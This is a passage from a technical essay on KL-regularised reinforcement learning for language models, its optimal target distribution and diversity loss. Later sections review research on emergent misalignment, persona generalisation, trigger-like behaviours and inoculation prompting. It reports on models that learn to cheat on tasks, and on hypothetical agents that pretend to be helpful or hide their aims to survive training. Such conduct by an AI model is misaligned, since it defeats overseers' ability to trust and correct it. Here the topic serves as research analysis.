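This estimate is never negative, and its average over the model's outputs is KL(π‖π0). But if the code treats the sampled outputs as fixed and differentiates the estimate, the average result is the gradient of the forward KL, KL(π0‖π), instead of the intended gradient of KL(π‖π0). GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, note that GRPO may have penalised the forward KL by accident.

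The two penalties have different optima. GX-Chen and colleagues show that with a forward penalty the best model is

π(x) = β · π0(x) / (Λ − r(x))

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen to make the probabilities sum to one. In the toy case at β = 0.5, with the original flawed rewards, Λ is about 2.0007 and the optimal model gives D 67% of the time. With the usual penalty it gives D 1.8% of the time. The forward KL is large when a model stops producing outputs that were common under the base model, but making a rare output common costs very little in itself.

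### Training with β set to zero

Setting β to zero, now a common choice in RLVR, leaves no posterior to approximate. Kruszewski and colleagues set β to zero by default in their experiments because they used an automatic check. *SAGE* (2026) cites several projects that removed the penalty, and warns that weakening it often destabilises training and leads to reward hacking or lower accuracy on single attempts. Small penalties are also still in use. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), which trains image generators on an AI judge's verdicts, sets β to 0.01 for image generation and 0.02 for editing.

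Without a penalty, the result depends on where training starts, how it moves and when it stops. In one idealised case, these together have the same effect as setting β. Suppose each step finds the exact optimum for the reward, with a penalty of weight 10 for moving away from the current model. The factors multiply, as in successive rounds of fine-tuning, so the model after k steps is π* with β = 10/k. Stopping after 20 steps gives β = 0.5, and after 100 steps β = 0.1. In the toy case with the flawed grader, accuracy would peak after about 32 steps and then fall as D came to dominate. A developer who stops when accuracy on a test set starts to drop has in effect chosen a β.

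The idealised steps keep A exactly 15 times as likely as B, but ordinary gradient ascent on the scores drove the ratio to 200. The reinforcement learning algorithms PPO and GRPO limit each step by clipping. Once a token's probability has changed by more than a set fraction in the rewarded direction, changing it further no longer improves the training objective. The change is measured from the model that produced the latest batch, so clipping limits how fast the model moves away from the base model but not how far it can eventually go. For example, if a token's probability can grow by 20% per batch, it can grow 95-fold over 25 batches.

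In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found that a KL penalty in their RLHF experiments acted much like early stopping. A model's true quality depended on how far it had moved from the base model, and the penalty mainly made it stop moving away sooner. They tested one family of models and one set of training choices, but the result suggests that developers who drop the penalty and watch for declining quality may lose less than the mathematics implies.

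Models trained without a KL penalty may also stay near the base model in some respects. Kruszewski and colleagues had each of their trained models write 16 proofs of one theorem. The base model assigned high probability to the proofs from every model, including those trained at β = 0. This is only one theorem, and a model can keep to outputs that are likely under the base model while no longer producing most of them. The GRPO-trained model, for example, wrote the same proof 16 times.

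### The best possible reward at each divergence

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) measures how far trained models fall short of π* in practice by calculating the highest reward any model could achieve at a given KL divergence from the base model.

They start from an exact formula for how much reward π* gains over the base model. As in DPO, r(x) = β · ln(π*(x)/π0(x)) + β · ln Z. Averaging both sides over the outputs of π*, and then over those of the base model, gives

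expected reward under π* = β · KL(π*‖π0) + β · ln Z

expected reward under π0 = −β · KL(π0‖π*) + β · ln Z

Subtracting the second line from the first removes Z:

gain in reward = β · [ KL(π*‖π0) + KL(π0‖π*) ]

The sum in brackets is the Jeffreys divergence. In the toy case at β = 1, the expected reward rises from 0.322 to 0.568, a gain of 0.246, and the two divergences are 0.126 and 0.120 nats. At β = 0.1, the divergences are 6.75 and 9.89 nats, so the gain is 0.1 × 16.64, or 1.66. The formula holds for any distribution of rewards.

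Both divergences involve π*, which nobody can sample from cheaply. Monteiro Paes and colleagues therefore rewrite the gain as a covariance under the base model, between the reward r and the factor exp(r/β)/Z. To estimate it, a developer draws many outputs from the base model, scores them, and gives each the weight exp(r/β). The weighted average of the rewards estimates the expected reward under π*, and subtracting the plain average gives the gain. The divergence comes from the same samples:

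KL(π*‖π0) ≈ (weighted average reward)/β − ln(average weight)

Repeating this for many values of β traces out the curve of the best reward against divergence without training anything. The estimates usually settled with fewer than 1,000 samples per prompt, but needed more when β was small. The toy case shows why, since at β = 0.1 a sample of 200 answers that doesn't include D would give an estimated gain of about 0.68 instead of 1.66.

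Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared four methods with this limit on two tasks:

| Task | Base model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising Reddit posts | Pythia-1B, fine-tuned to summarise | Pythia-1B, trained on human comparisons of summaries |
| Responding safely to prompts that invite harmful answers | Zephyr-7B | Trained on pairs of responses from a safety dataset |

They calculated the limit from 10,000 samples per prompt, with β between 0.01 and 10. For PPO, GRPO and DPO they searched widely over training settings and reported the best runs. For best-of-n they varied n from 1 to 10,000 and measured the divergence with the estimator of Beirami and colleagues, which avoids the error in the usual formula.

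At every divergence tested, best-of-n was on or close to the limit, while PPO, GRPO and DPO were substantially below it on both tasks. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest that the trained models may have learned from too few samples per prompt or that the rewards may have been poorly scaled, but they do not determine the cause.

The shortfall in expected reward reflects how far a trained model is from the posterior. If the trained model and π* are equally far from the base model, the identity for the objective J implies that their difference in expected reward is β times the reverse KL from the trained model to π*. In the toy case, the expected reward of best-of-16 was 0.03 lower than that of the π* at β ≈ 0.28, so the divergence between the two is 0.03/0.28, or about 0.1 nats. When PPO falls well below the curve, it has therefore also failed to approximate the posterior at that distance,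 and part of its divergence from the base model comes from changes that did not increase reward.

The comparison favours best-of-n in two ways. First, however small β is, the estimated limit can't exceed the highest reward in its 10,000 samples, which is about what best-of-10,000 returns. Some of the agreement at the far end of the curve therefore comes from the way the limit is estimated. The agreement is more convincing in the middle of the curve, where 1,000 samples are enough for the estimate. Second, DPO is scored by a reward model it never used.

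Near the far end, best-of-n generates almost 10,000 outputs per request and scores each one with the reward model. A trained model can therefore be the sensible choice for a service with millions of users, even if it falls well short of the limit.

### The square-root pattern

The new formula also helps explain the square-root relation between reward and KL divergence that Korbak and colleagues left unexplained. For normally distributed rewards with standard deviation σ, the two divergences are equal, so the gain is σ · √(2 · KL), as derived earlier. For other rewards, the same formula holds approximately near the base model. In the toy case at β = 1, it gives a gain of 0.236, while the true gain is 0.246.

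The square-root formula can be badly wrong far from the base model. Suppose the reward is 1 for a text that contains "Paris", which GPT-2 writes in about one text in 2,000. A model that always uses the word is 7.6 nats from GPT-2 and gains almost a full point of reward. With σ = 0.022, the formula predicts a gain of only 0.09. Monteiro Paes and colleagues report that Youssef Mroueh and Apoorva Nitsure had already proved an upper bound of this square-root form for rewards without heavy tails, but the actual gain can follow a very different curve below the bound.

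A simpler argument applies to models partway through training, which need not lie on the optimal curve. When a model first moves away from the base model along any smooth path, its reward changes in proportion to the distance moved, and its KL divergence in proportion to the square of that distance. Reward therefore rises in proportion to the square root of KL under both good and bad training methods, though more slowly under bad ones. It is still unclear why this pattern persists over many nats.

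### The case against the target

Models trained with RLVR often give less varied answers than their base models. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the objective itself causes this loss of variety, so even perfect training with unlimited computing power would produce it.

If two answers are equally likely under the base model and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001, a common setting, π* makes the better one e¹⁰⁰ (about 10⁴³) times as likely, so a small difference in reward effectively leaves only one answer. Answers with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities from the base model at every β, as A and B do.

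For two answers to be equally likely under π*, the less common one must have a higher reward. The required difference is

r(y) − r(z) = β · ln( π0(z)/π0(y) )

GX-Chen and colleagues use this to change the rewards in a method they call mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA). The developer sets a reward threshold for good outputs. In each batch, the program finds the good output z with the highest base probability and gives every other good output y the reward r(z) + β · ln(π0(z)/π0(y)). Rewards below the threshold don't change. In the toy case with a perfect checker and β = 0.5, B's reward rises from 1 to 2.35, and the new target gives A and B 43% each and C 13%.

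In the first test of MARA, Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, was trained to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one of the runs without MARA ended up producing only one of the numbers. With MARA, many runs produced both numbers about equally often and still learned the format.

This result supports their proposed fix better than their explanation of the collapse. Most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, which the base model preferred, but some settled on 2. Under π* the two numbers would have kept the base model's proportions, so a model that only outputs 2 does not match π*. The feedback loop in training explains these runs more naturally, since a chance lead for either number tends to grow.

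A second test used an ordinary chat task, with Qwen3-1.7B and a learned reward model. A different reward model then scored the answers to a separate set of creative prompts:

| Method | Reward from the second model | Distinct kinds of answer | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL penalty | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
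| MARA, forward KL penalty | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

Adding MARA to the RLOO algorithm improved the rewards, and the forward version gave clearly more kinds of answer. But the reverse version's gain of 0.26 kinds over RLOO is about the size of the standard error, and by the semantic measure every trained model was less varied than the base model. In a drug-design task, MARA found 6,834 promising molecules on average, compared with 6,569 for the standard method, though by one measure their structures were no more varied.

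MARA treats every output above the threshold as equally good. With the flawed grader in the toy case and a threshold of 1, the target at β = 0.5 gives A, B and D 30% each, so D's share rises from 1.8% to 30%. For long texts, a correct proof has an enormous number of clumsy variants that also pass, and a target that makes every passing text equally likely would put almost all its probability on them. Training never reaches this target because the model only learns from texts it produces, but the target is still hard to justify as a goal for long outputs.

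### The case against reverse KL

Kruszewski and colleagues defend the posterior as the training target, which for a pass/fail reward is the base model conditioned on passing. They blame the loss of diversity on the reverse KL divergence, which KL-regularised training minimises.

The reverse KL is not very sensitive to good outputs that the model never produces, whereas the forward KL becomes very large if the model misses any substantial part of the target. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this contrast matters only for a model that can't represent the target. A flexible enough model reaches the same target by minimising either divergence. Whether language models are flexible enough is disputed, and Dymetman, one of Kruszewski's co-authors, argues that they often aren't.

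The reverse KL can't be minimised when the target is the conditioned base model. A language model gives every text some probability, but the target gives wrong answers zero probability, so the reverse KL is infinite. The forward KL is finite, and the simplest way to minimise it is to imitate outputs drawn from the target, for example by fine-tuning on the base model's correct answers.

Reward-weighted fine-tuning does the same for graded rewards, but it becomes erratic when β is small. In the toy case at β = 0.1, a single D in a batch of 1,000 outputs gets 98.6% of the weight. But 37% of batches of this size contain no D, and the model then learns to produce A and B.

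Kruszewski and colleagues instead train on the model's own outputs, using a family of measures called α-divergences. An α near 0 gives the forward KL and an α near 1 the reverse KL. If p is the conditioned base model, each output receives the reward

(p(x)/π(x))^(1−α) − 1

with a cap of 10 to keep training stable. Suppose that in the toy case the model now gives A 99% of the time and B 0.5%, while the target shares are 93.75% and 6.25%. With α = 0.25, B's reward is 5.6, A's is slightly below zero, and a wrong answer's is −1, so training pushes B back up. With α = 0.999, A and B both get almost exactly zero and a wrong answer still gets −1. That is an ordinary pass/fail reward, shifted down by one.

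They tested this on theorem proving in Lean, a language in which a program can check every proof. The base model was a seven-billion-parameter prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT. They trained on about 10,000 theorems, kept 200 for testing, and measured how often at least one of k attempts succeeded:

- GRPO with β = 0 was far better than the base model on a single attempt, but the base model overtook it by 16 attempts.
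- With α = 0.25, the new method solved the most theorems in 256 attempts and was still clearly better than the base model on one.
- With α = 0.999 or so, its single-attempt accuracy matched that of ordinary reinforcement learning, and it usually solved more theorems over many attempts.
- GRPO with a strong penalty, β = 0.1, also kept most of the base model's range. After 256 attempts per theorem, only three theorems that the base model could solve had become unsolved.

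The last result complicates the case against reverse KL, because that run minimised a reverse KL and lost little. The run that lost the most had no penalty, so it wasn't approximating a posterior by any divergence. Changing the divergence alters both the best reachable model and the path that training takes, and Kruszewski and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't separate these effects.

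Covering the target can also greatly reduce accuracy. In the three-digit example, the handicapped model that minimises the forward KL passes 39% of the time, hardly better than the base model's 35%. It keeps the target's variety by writing mostly wrong sequences.

### Two meanings of diversity

GX-Chen and colleagues want all good answers to be about equally likely, while Kruszewski and colleagues want to keep the spread that the base model already had. The toy case with a perfect checker separates the two:

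| Model | Share of B among correct answers | Chance that two correct answers differ |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers equally likely, as MARA intends | 50% | 50% |
| Base model conditioned on a correct answer | 6.25% | 12% |
| Gradient ascent at β = 0, stopped at 99% accuracy | 0.5% | 1% |

The complaint about the target refers to the drop from 50% to 12%, and the complaint about training to the drop from 12% to 1%. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that a KL penalty prevents collapse because every output keeps some probability under π*. This is a third and much weaker meaning of preventing collapse, since it holds even when one output has 98.6% of the probability.

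For pass/fail rewards, we can distinguish the two complaints by measurement. For any positive β, π* has a higher success rate than the base model on every problem, so the base model could never overtake it when both make the same number of attempts. The base model did overtake the GRPO-trained model on the Lean theorems, so GRPO had not reached any such π*. Two correct answers to the same problem are also as likely to differ under π* as under the base model, so if that probability falls during training, the trained model has failed to match the target.

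d'Aliberti and colleagues measured exactly this chance. Their benchmark, ModeBench, has problems with several valid solutions, such as colouring a graph, and a program that identifies which solution an answer used. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with three algorithms on five kinds of problem, and correct answers became less varied in 14 of the 15 comparisons. On Python problems, the model had solved 73 of 128 test prompts in more than one way before training, and as few as 22 afterwards. Their averages cover only prompts with enough correct answers, and training changes which prompts those are, but that is unlikely to produce so consistent a decline.

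On this evidence, training causes most of the diversity loss under pass/fail rewards, and models don't gain diversity because the target never adds any. With graded rewards and a small β, GX-Chen and colleagues are right that the target itself is narrow, so approximating it more closely would reduce diversity further.

Experiments with other divergences have had mixed results. Li et al. (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, penalised the forward KL from the base model, or a related symmetric divergence, and reported better performance on both single and repeated attempts in mathematics and database queries. But *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that a reverse penalty worked better than a forward one on mathematics with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, probably because the forward penalty kept the answers more random than was useful. Changing the penalty also changes the target, so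 neither experiment tests which divergence best approximates a fixed π*.

The two divergences may also affect forgetting differently. Li et al. attribute the loss of old skills to the reverse KL, while the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how the reverse KL could protect them. A model that learns from its own outputs can shift the part of its distribution relevant to the new task and leave the rest unchanged, whereas learning to imitate a fixed target may move probability away from what the model knew before.

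Some recent methods aim for even coverage, including the one in *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), which compares the outputs in each batch and pushes those with equal rewards towards equal likelihood. On a set of hard optimisation problems, such as finding short routes, models trained this way scored 43.9% on a measure of solution quality, compared with 40.1% for GRPO. The method balances only solutions that appear in the same batch, so it does not restore one that the model has stopped producing.

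d'Aliberti and colleagues address that weakness by storing one example of every correct solution the model finds during training and rehearsing all of them equally often. Across three sizes of model, this raised both accuracy and the variety of correct answers. The stored solutions no longer depend on the model sampling them again, which breaks the feedback loop, though a solution that the model never finds in the first place remains out of reach.

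## Which condition a reward signal imposes

The KL-regularised objective averages reward and KL penalty over the training prompts, so two models that behave identically on those prompts get the same score, however much they differ elsewhere. Even an exact match to π* on every training prompt would therefore leave a model's behaviour on other prompts open.

The same network answers every prompt, though, so changing its answers to some prompts changes its answers to others. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu et al., 2026) mentions an example from OpenAI, which trained a chatbot with a reward for metaphors about creatures when it had a "nerdy" persona prompt. The chatbot then brought up goblins in conversations where they were out of place.

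### Kinder people or censored text

One example, from an online discussion of fine-tuning as conditioning, is a reward for positive sentiment. The model could learn to write cheerful text as if people were kinder than the pretraining data suggested, or as if the law suppressed negative text. Both explanations fit the reward, but the first makes stories about people helping each other more likely, while the second could make them rarer because it implies a society with little trust.

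Here is a version with made-up numbers. A base model has learned from reviews and private letters, and is unsure which of three worlds they come from:

| World | Prior probability | Chance that a review is positive | Chance that a lost wallet comes back, in a letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| People are kinder | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Negative text is censored | 0.08 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

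A developer rewards a model only for positive reviews, and someone later asks it for a letter about a lost wallet. Before training, the wallet is returned in 48% of the model's letters. If the reward is equivalent to conditioning on one positive review, Bayes' rule lowers that figure to 47%. If it is equivalent to conditioning on 20 positive reviews from the same world, the probability of the ordinary world falls close to zero, and the wallet is returned in 32% of letters.

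More reviews can't help distinguish the kinder world from the censored one, because positive reviews are equally likely in both. The odds therefore stay at one to four. If they were four to one, the wallet would come back in 68% of letters. The formula for π* also doesn't determine whether to count one review or 20, because it reweights the outputs for each prompt separately.

The inference also depends on what the model already knows. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn et al., 2023) gives the example of conditioning a model on the news that Evan Hubinger is leaving the San Francisco Bay Area. A model that knows little about him might infer that he is going home to his family, while one that knows he grew up there might infer an earthquake.

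### The RLHF conditioning hypothesis

All of this assumes the RLHF conditioning hypothesis, which holds that the fine-tuned model is still a predictor and not an agent with aims of its own. Hubinger and colleagues call the hypothesis "plausible, but uncertain". If it is true, developers can look for a safe condition and choose a reward that selects it. An agent might keep pursuing its own aim whatever condition they chose, and hide that it was doing so.

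One argument for the hypothesis is that RLHF starts from a model that is plausibly a predictor, and the optimum of RLHF with a KL penalty is a conditional distribution of that model. Hubinger and colleagues also cite Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who found that larger models reached higher true quality after RLHF mainly because they started higher, as expected if scale improves the prior and RLHF only conditions it. Hubinger and colleagues concede that other accounts may well predict the same result.

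The paper cites the loss of variety in trained models as evidence against the hypothesis, because it suggests that training misses the posterior. The paper also describes two ways a predictor could turn into an agent.

A base model has to predict people who plan, so it probably contains machinery for planning. Rewarding helpfulness might at first make the model predict a very helpful agent. Further training could then remove everything except that agent's planning, which the model would use directly to choose its outputs.

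The other is about simplicity. A prompt gives the condition as input, whereas fine-tuning has to store it in the weights. If the condition is complicated, an agent with a plain goal may be simpler for training to produce. Such an agent would work out what earns reward and produce it in order to survive training.

Hubinger and colleagues think developers can guard against the first of these by mixing ordinary next-token training into RLHF, or by using a KL penalty, so that the model has to remain a good general predictor. Mixing in ordinary text looks like the better safeguard, because it tests the model on far more than the fine-tuning prompts. A KL penalty on those prompts constrains only output probabilities, so an agent that reproduces the right probabilities satisfies it as well as a predictor does.

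Even if the hypothesis holds, the developer may not know which condition the reward has selected. A reward for helpfulness could select either "This is a very helpful AI" or "This is an AI pretending to be helpful", and both would earn the same reward as long as the pretence lasted.

### What better rewards can settle

Hubinger and colleagues propose two remedies: rewards equal to the log-probability of a yes-or-no property, and bounded rewards. These address only part of this ambiguity.

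With a log-probability reward and β = 1, we can state the condition in words, such as "raters would call this text positive". But this does not explain why the texts meet the condition. Even if the reward in the wallet example were exactly the log-probability that a review is positive, the censored world would still be four times as likely as the kinder one.

A rater also has to be able to observe the property. Hubinger and colleagues compare a language model to a system that predicts what a camera will show. A developer can condition on the camera showing a diamond in a vault, but not on the diamond being there. Similarly, if raters estimate whether an answer is helpful, the condition is that the answer looks helpful to them, and an AI pretending to be helpful meets that condition.

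A bounded reward protects against extreme scores, but it doesn't identify the condition or limit what the network infers from many outputs combined. If each of 20 outputs doubles the odds of one world over another, together they multiply those odds by about a million.

To separate kindness from censorship, the developer would have to score outputs on which the two differ, such as the letters, so someone would have to think of the difference beforehand.

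### Whether the label matters for safety

In an online debate about the value of RLHF research, one participant preferred conditioning to fine-tuning because a pure predictor has no goals. The participant argued that it might imitate a dangerous agent but would not work against the people studying it. A critic replied that with either method the model produces actions that people expect to have certain effects, and asked what interventions conditioning makes possible. The critic saw no important safety property that a predictor of internet text has and a predictor of human demonstrators lacks.

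The defender offered an example with two models. Developers train the first using a reward from probes that read its internal activity for signs of truthfulness. The second learns only to copy the first one's outputs, until their outputs are practically identical. The first model should still score higher for truthfulness on the probes, because its training optimised that score.

This difference matters to anyone who monitors models' internals, but the two models' outputs have the same effects on the world. The defender accepted the point about human demonstrators and narrowed the worry to training that reaches something like good predictions by an indirect route that can be exploited.

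A model might also mislead people without imitating someone dishonest. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) imagine a model that can imitate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to be knowledgeable in general but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could imitate a lying Alice, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, in which case the user is misinformed even though Bob is sincere.

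The critic therefore seems right that calling a system a predictor does not make its outputs safe. The label could still be useful if it helped developers foresee what a model will do on new prompts, and several groups have run experiments relevant to this question since 2025.

### Personas as hypotheses

Marks and colleagues apply Bayesian updating to characters instead of single outputs. Under *the persona selection model*, pretraining gives a language model a distribution over the characters, or personas, that the assistant in a dialogue might have. Each training example, an input x with an output y, is then evidence that raises the probability of personas that would probably have answered x with y and lowers the probability of the others. The text of a later conversation narrows the resulting posterior further.

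π* does not link one prompt to another, but the same personas are candidates on every prompt, so evidence from one prompt bears on all the others.

Suppose the model starts with a 1% probability that the assistant is malicious and 99% that it means well. A malicious assistant puts a security flaw in its code half the time, and a well-meaning one does so once in 200 times. One flawed program raises the probability of malice to about 50%, and a second raises it to 99%. But if the user asked for flawed code to show to students, both kinds of assistant would write it, so the example is evidence for neither.

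Even if a network's behaviour fits a Bayesian calculation, training may not perform that calculation. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) discusses experiments that compared small networks with exact Bayesian predictions. It concludes that trained models can approximate these predictions in controlled tasks, but that this does not make gradient training a Bayesian update over the network's weights.

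Marks and colleagues themselves consider the strict view, that fine-tuning is conditioning, "somewhat too strong". In their most informative experiment, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user flips a coin to choose between two tasks, a harmless probability problem and a request for help with a mass poisoning. In the model's continuations, the coin landed on the harmless task 88% of the time and on the poisoning 1% of the time. The pattern held over 50 variants, whereas the base model typically gave the two results about equal probability.

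The outcome of a coin flip doesn't depend on who is about to answer, so a predictor that had changed only in how it modelled the assistant should have stayed near 50%. Marks and colleagues suggest that the assistant's preferences may influence other text, or that the model may have learned to predict stories that turn out as the assistant would prefer. Either would be a looser change than the Bayesian account describes. However, they also find that trained models usually continue text outside the chat format much as base models do. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the chat format, it continued the text as if the request were part of a data file.

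### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers to coding requests that contained security flaws nobody had asked for. The models then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice, which the researchers called emergent misalignment. Training on secure code did not have this effect. Training on the same flawed code apparently did not either when users had requested it for a legitimate purpose, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues report in *Conditional misalignment* (2026).

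The persona account explains all three results, since only unrequested flaws are evidence of malice. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) instead describes narrow fine-tuning as eroding a model's safety training. The controls rule out the simplest version of this account, in which any fine-tuning has that effect. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that fine-tuning on a particular character leaves general capabilities intact, so the model is not getting worse at everything. But training on flawed code could still erode safety training specifically, without the model inferring anything about character.

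Another experiment that Marks and colleagues discuss is harder to explain by the erosion of safety training. A model that had learned to use archaic names for birds began to answer other questions as if it were living in the 19th century, and said that there were 38 US states. Safety training has nothing to do with the number of states, but an inference about who would use such names, and when, easily explains the answer.

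The persona account is compatible with almost any rate of misalignment, so measured rates hardly test it. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, trained four open models on 5,400 subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or computer security. Between 17% and 35% of the models' answers to open-ended questions were then misaligned, compared with less than 0.5% after training on good answers. Even if each harmful answer were independent evidence of malice, so that 5,400 of them left practically no doubt, a malicious character need not show its malice every time. Harmful answers also fit a sarcastic character.

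Vetter and colleagues also examined the networks with sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into features that people can often interpret. When they strengthened a single feature that normally responds to attempts to put an assistant into an "evil" mode, 62% of an aligned model's answers became misaligned. Strengthening randomly chosen features had almost no effect. Among a million web documents, those that most activated the harmful features included stories about villains and domination.

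*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) similarly found that directions for character traits taken from early in pretraining could still steer the finished model. Fine-tuning therefore seems to draw on characters that pretraining supplied, as the persona account requires. But any learner that strengthens old features more easily than it builds new ones would do the same, so this does not show that fine-tuning weighs those characters by Bayes' rule.

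Training on the villain stories did not reliably make models misaligned, but training on machine-written questions and answers with the same content did. The persona account is consistent with this, because a story about a villain is not evidence that the assistant is one. Vetter and colleagues also say that machine-written phrasing may play a part, which the persona account does not predict.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that misalignment spreads to prompts that resemble the training data, and reject the persona explanation. They measured how far 822 prompts from real chatbot conversations lay from the average training prompt in the original model's internal representations. After training, closer prompts drew more malicious answers, and the rank correlation with distance averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Rewriting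 the training data in another format, such as turning medical advice into computer code, cut misalignment by 52.5% on average. When they instead prompted models to act evil, distance made no difference.

The correlation overstates how well distance predicts any one answer, because it compares averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and uses the network layer that gave the best result. Still, an assistant that had turned completely evil should be evil on every topic. Marks and colleagues do not claim such a complete change, since they let the persona vary with context. Their account is therefore compatible with the distance effect, but Li and colleagues' account predicts it. Similarity better predicts where the bad behaviour will appear, but it does not explain what form the behaviour takes, such as why security flaws should lead to praise for Nazis and not just to careless advice.

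A further result suggests that the outcome of fine-tuning depends on more than the evidence in the training data. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026), some runs changed only three neighbouring layers of the network, and the deeper those layers were, the less strongly an unsafe persona carried over to new kinds of prompt. A posterior over personas should not depend on which layers the developer adjusts.

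*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) compared training on bad medical advice with training on an equal number of answers in the voice of Ada Lovelace, the 19th-century mathematician. In a Llama model, the bad advice shifted an internal measure of what the model represents as true by 0.44, and the Lovelace answers shifted it by 0.17. Emergent misalignment may involve more than playing a part, though one harmless character is a narrow basis for comparison.

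### Changing the stated context

If training examples matter because of what they imply about the assistant, the same output should teach different things in different circumstances. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested this by adding an instruction to the training data that asked for the unwanted behaviour, then removing the instruction after training. They trained GPT-4.1 to answer maths problems in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model almost never used Spanish without that instruction, but still often wrote in capitals.

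The same method worked on insecure code. Training with "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in the prompt nearly eliminated emergent misalignment. A more specific instruction describing an assistant whose code often has subtle errors also worked, but a placebo with similar wording and no mention of errors did not.

Tan and colleagues offer two explanations. The instruction may explain away the apparent malice, or it may make the outputs less surprising, so that training changes the model less. These are hard to tell apart. Ordinary fine-tuning penalises a model by −ln P(y | x), so the model has little to learn from an output that the prompt already makes likely. Similarly, in the Bayesian calculation, an output that every persona would produce on request does not change the probability of any persona. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites earlier work in which instructions that elicited a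 trait more strongly also inoculated against it better, which both explanations predict.

The inoculated models' behaviour under other prompts is more informative. If the instruction had fully explained the bad outputs, training should have left no misalignment under those prompts, but Dubiński and colleagues found some. They retested GPT-4.1 after training it on flawed code that users had requested for teaching. Its answers to the standard questions were almost never misaligned, but when the researchers presented the same questions as material for a class, 7.1% were. For GPT-4o, the rate was only 0.3%.

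In one experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained on 3,000 ordinary examples mixed with 90 questions whose answers matched Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for favourite composer. The 90 questions shared an unusual formatting instruction. After training, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question included that instruction. Adding "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training brought this rate close to zero, but putting the sentence back after training raised it to nearly 100%.

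The instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought back the Hitler persona at a substantial rate, although the results varied a lot between training runs. If the network had reasoned from the instruction's meaning, the persona would have become less likely. The network seems to have learned to respond to the familiar words, which is evidence for association over inference.

Results from mixed training data are less clear evidence. After training on 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful answers, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers at most 0.4% of the time on the standard questions, but 25% of the time when it had to format its answers as Python strings. Bayesian conditioning can explain this, because no uniformly malicious or uniformly helpful persona fits both kinds of example, so a persona that turns malicious around code gains probability. Li and colleagues' similarity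 account predicts the same pattern with fewer assumptions.

Most of these experiments used outputs that the model had not written itself, whereas reinforcement learning uses the model's own. Dubiński and colleagues therefore trained GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, under an instruction to give wrong answers. After training on answers it had written itself, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned responses to 11.6% of other questions under that instruction, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. After training on its own answers, it also no longer gave any misaligned responses under an instruction with the opposite meaning. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the same improvement in a similar test, but Qwen3-32B did not. RLHF may therefore leave fewer odd triggers than these experiments suggest, though not reliably.

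Zhao and colleagues studied which contexts let a trained behaviour spread beyond the prompt used in training. They trained 120 models, one for each combination of two base models, four behaviours and 15 system prompts (standing instructions placed before the user's request). A behaviour spread further when the model's internal state under the training prompt was close to its state with no special instructions, which they call the default persona. The correlation between distance from the default and confinement to the training prompt was 0.72 for one base model and 0.59 for the other.

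They then changed the distance directly, by teaching a model to respond under a "playful" prompt as it did by default. Before this step, training the model to be sycophantic under the playful prompt made it 26 percentage points more sycophantic there than under other prompts. Afterwards, the same training produced a gap of only 5.6 points. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but the result would also follow if behaviour spread between similar internal states, without any posterior over characters.

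A final experiment used reinforcement learning that normally led models to cheat on 42% to 55% of tasks. A KL penalty that preserved a reference persona cut this to at most 0.2% under every prompt tested, and the model kept its gains in accuracy. Such a penalty could work whether or not the network infers anything about characters, because it acts directly on the behaviour the developer wants to keep.

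## What a KL penalty guarantees about unwanted behaviour

A KL penalty acts directly on output probabilities, so some of its effects on unwanted behaviour follow from the formula for π*, regardless of what a network infers about characters. A behaviour here means any set of outputs to one prompt, such as all programs with a security flaw. Its probability is the total probability of the outputs in that set. The limits derived from the formula hold for π*, but a trained model that doesn't reach π* can violate them.

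### How far a probability can move

The formula for π* implies that an output the base model cannot produce stays impossible. Other measures of distance lack this property. One example is total variation distance, the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into another. *RL, but Don’t Do Anything I Wouldn’t Do* proves that under a limit on this distance, only the highest-scoring actions become more likely, even if the base model is perfectly trustworthy. In the toy case, a limit of 0.1 would let D rise from 0.1% to 10.1%, and would let an answer that started at zero rise to 10%.

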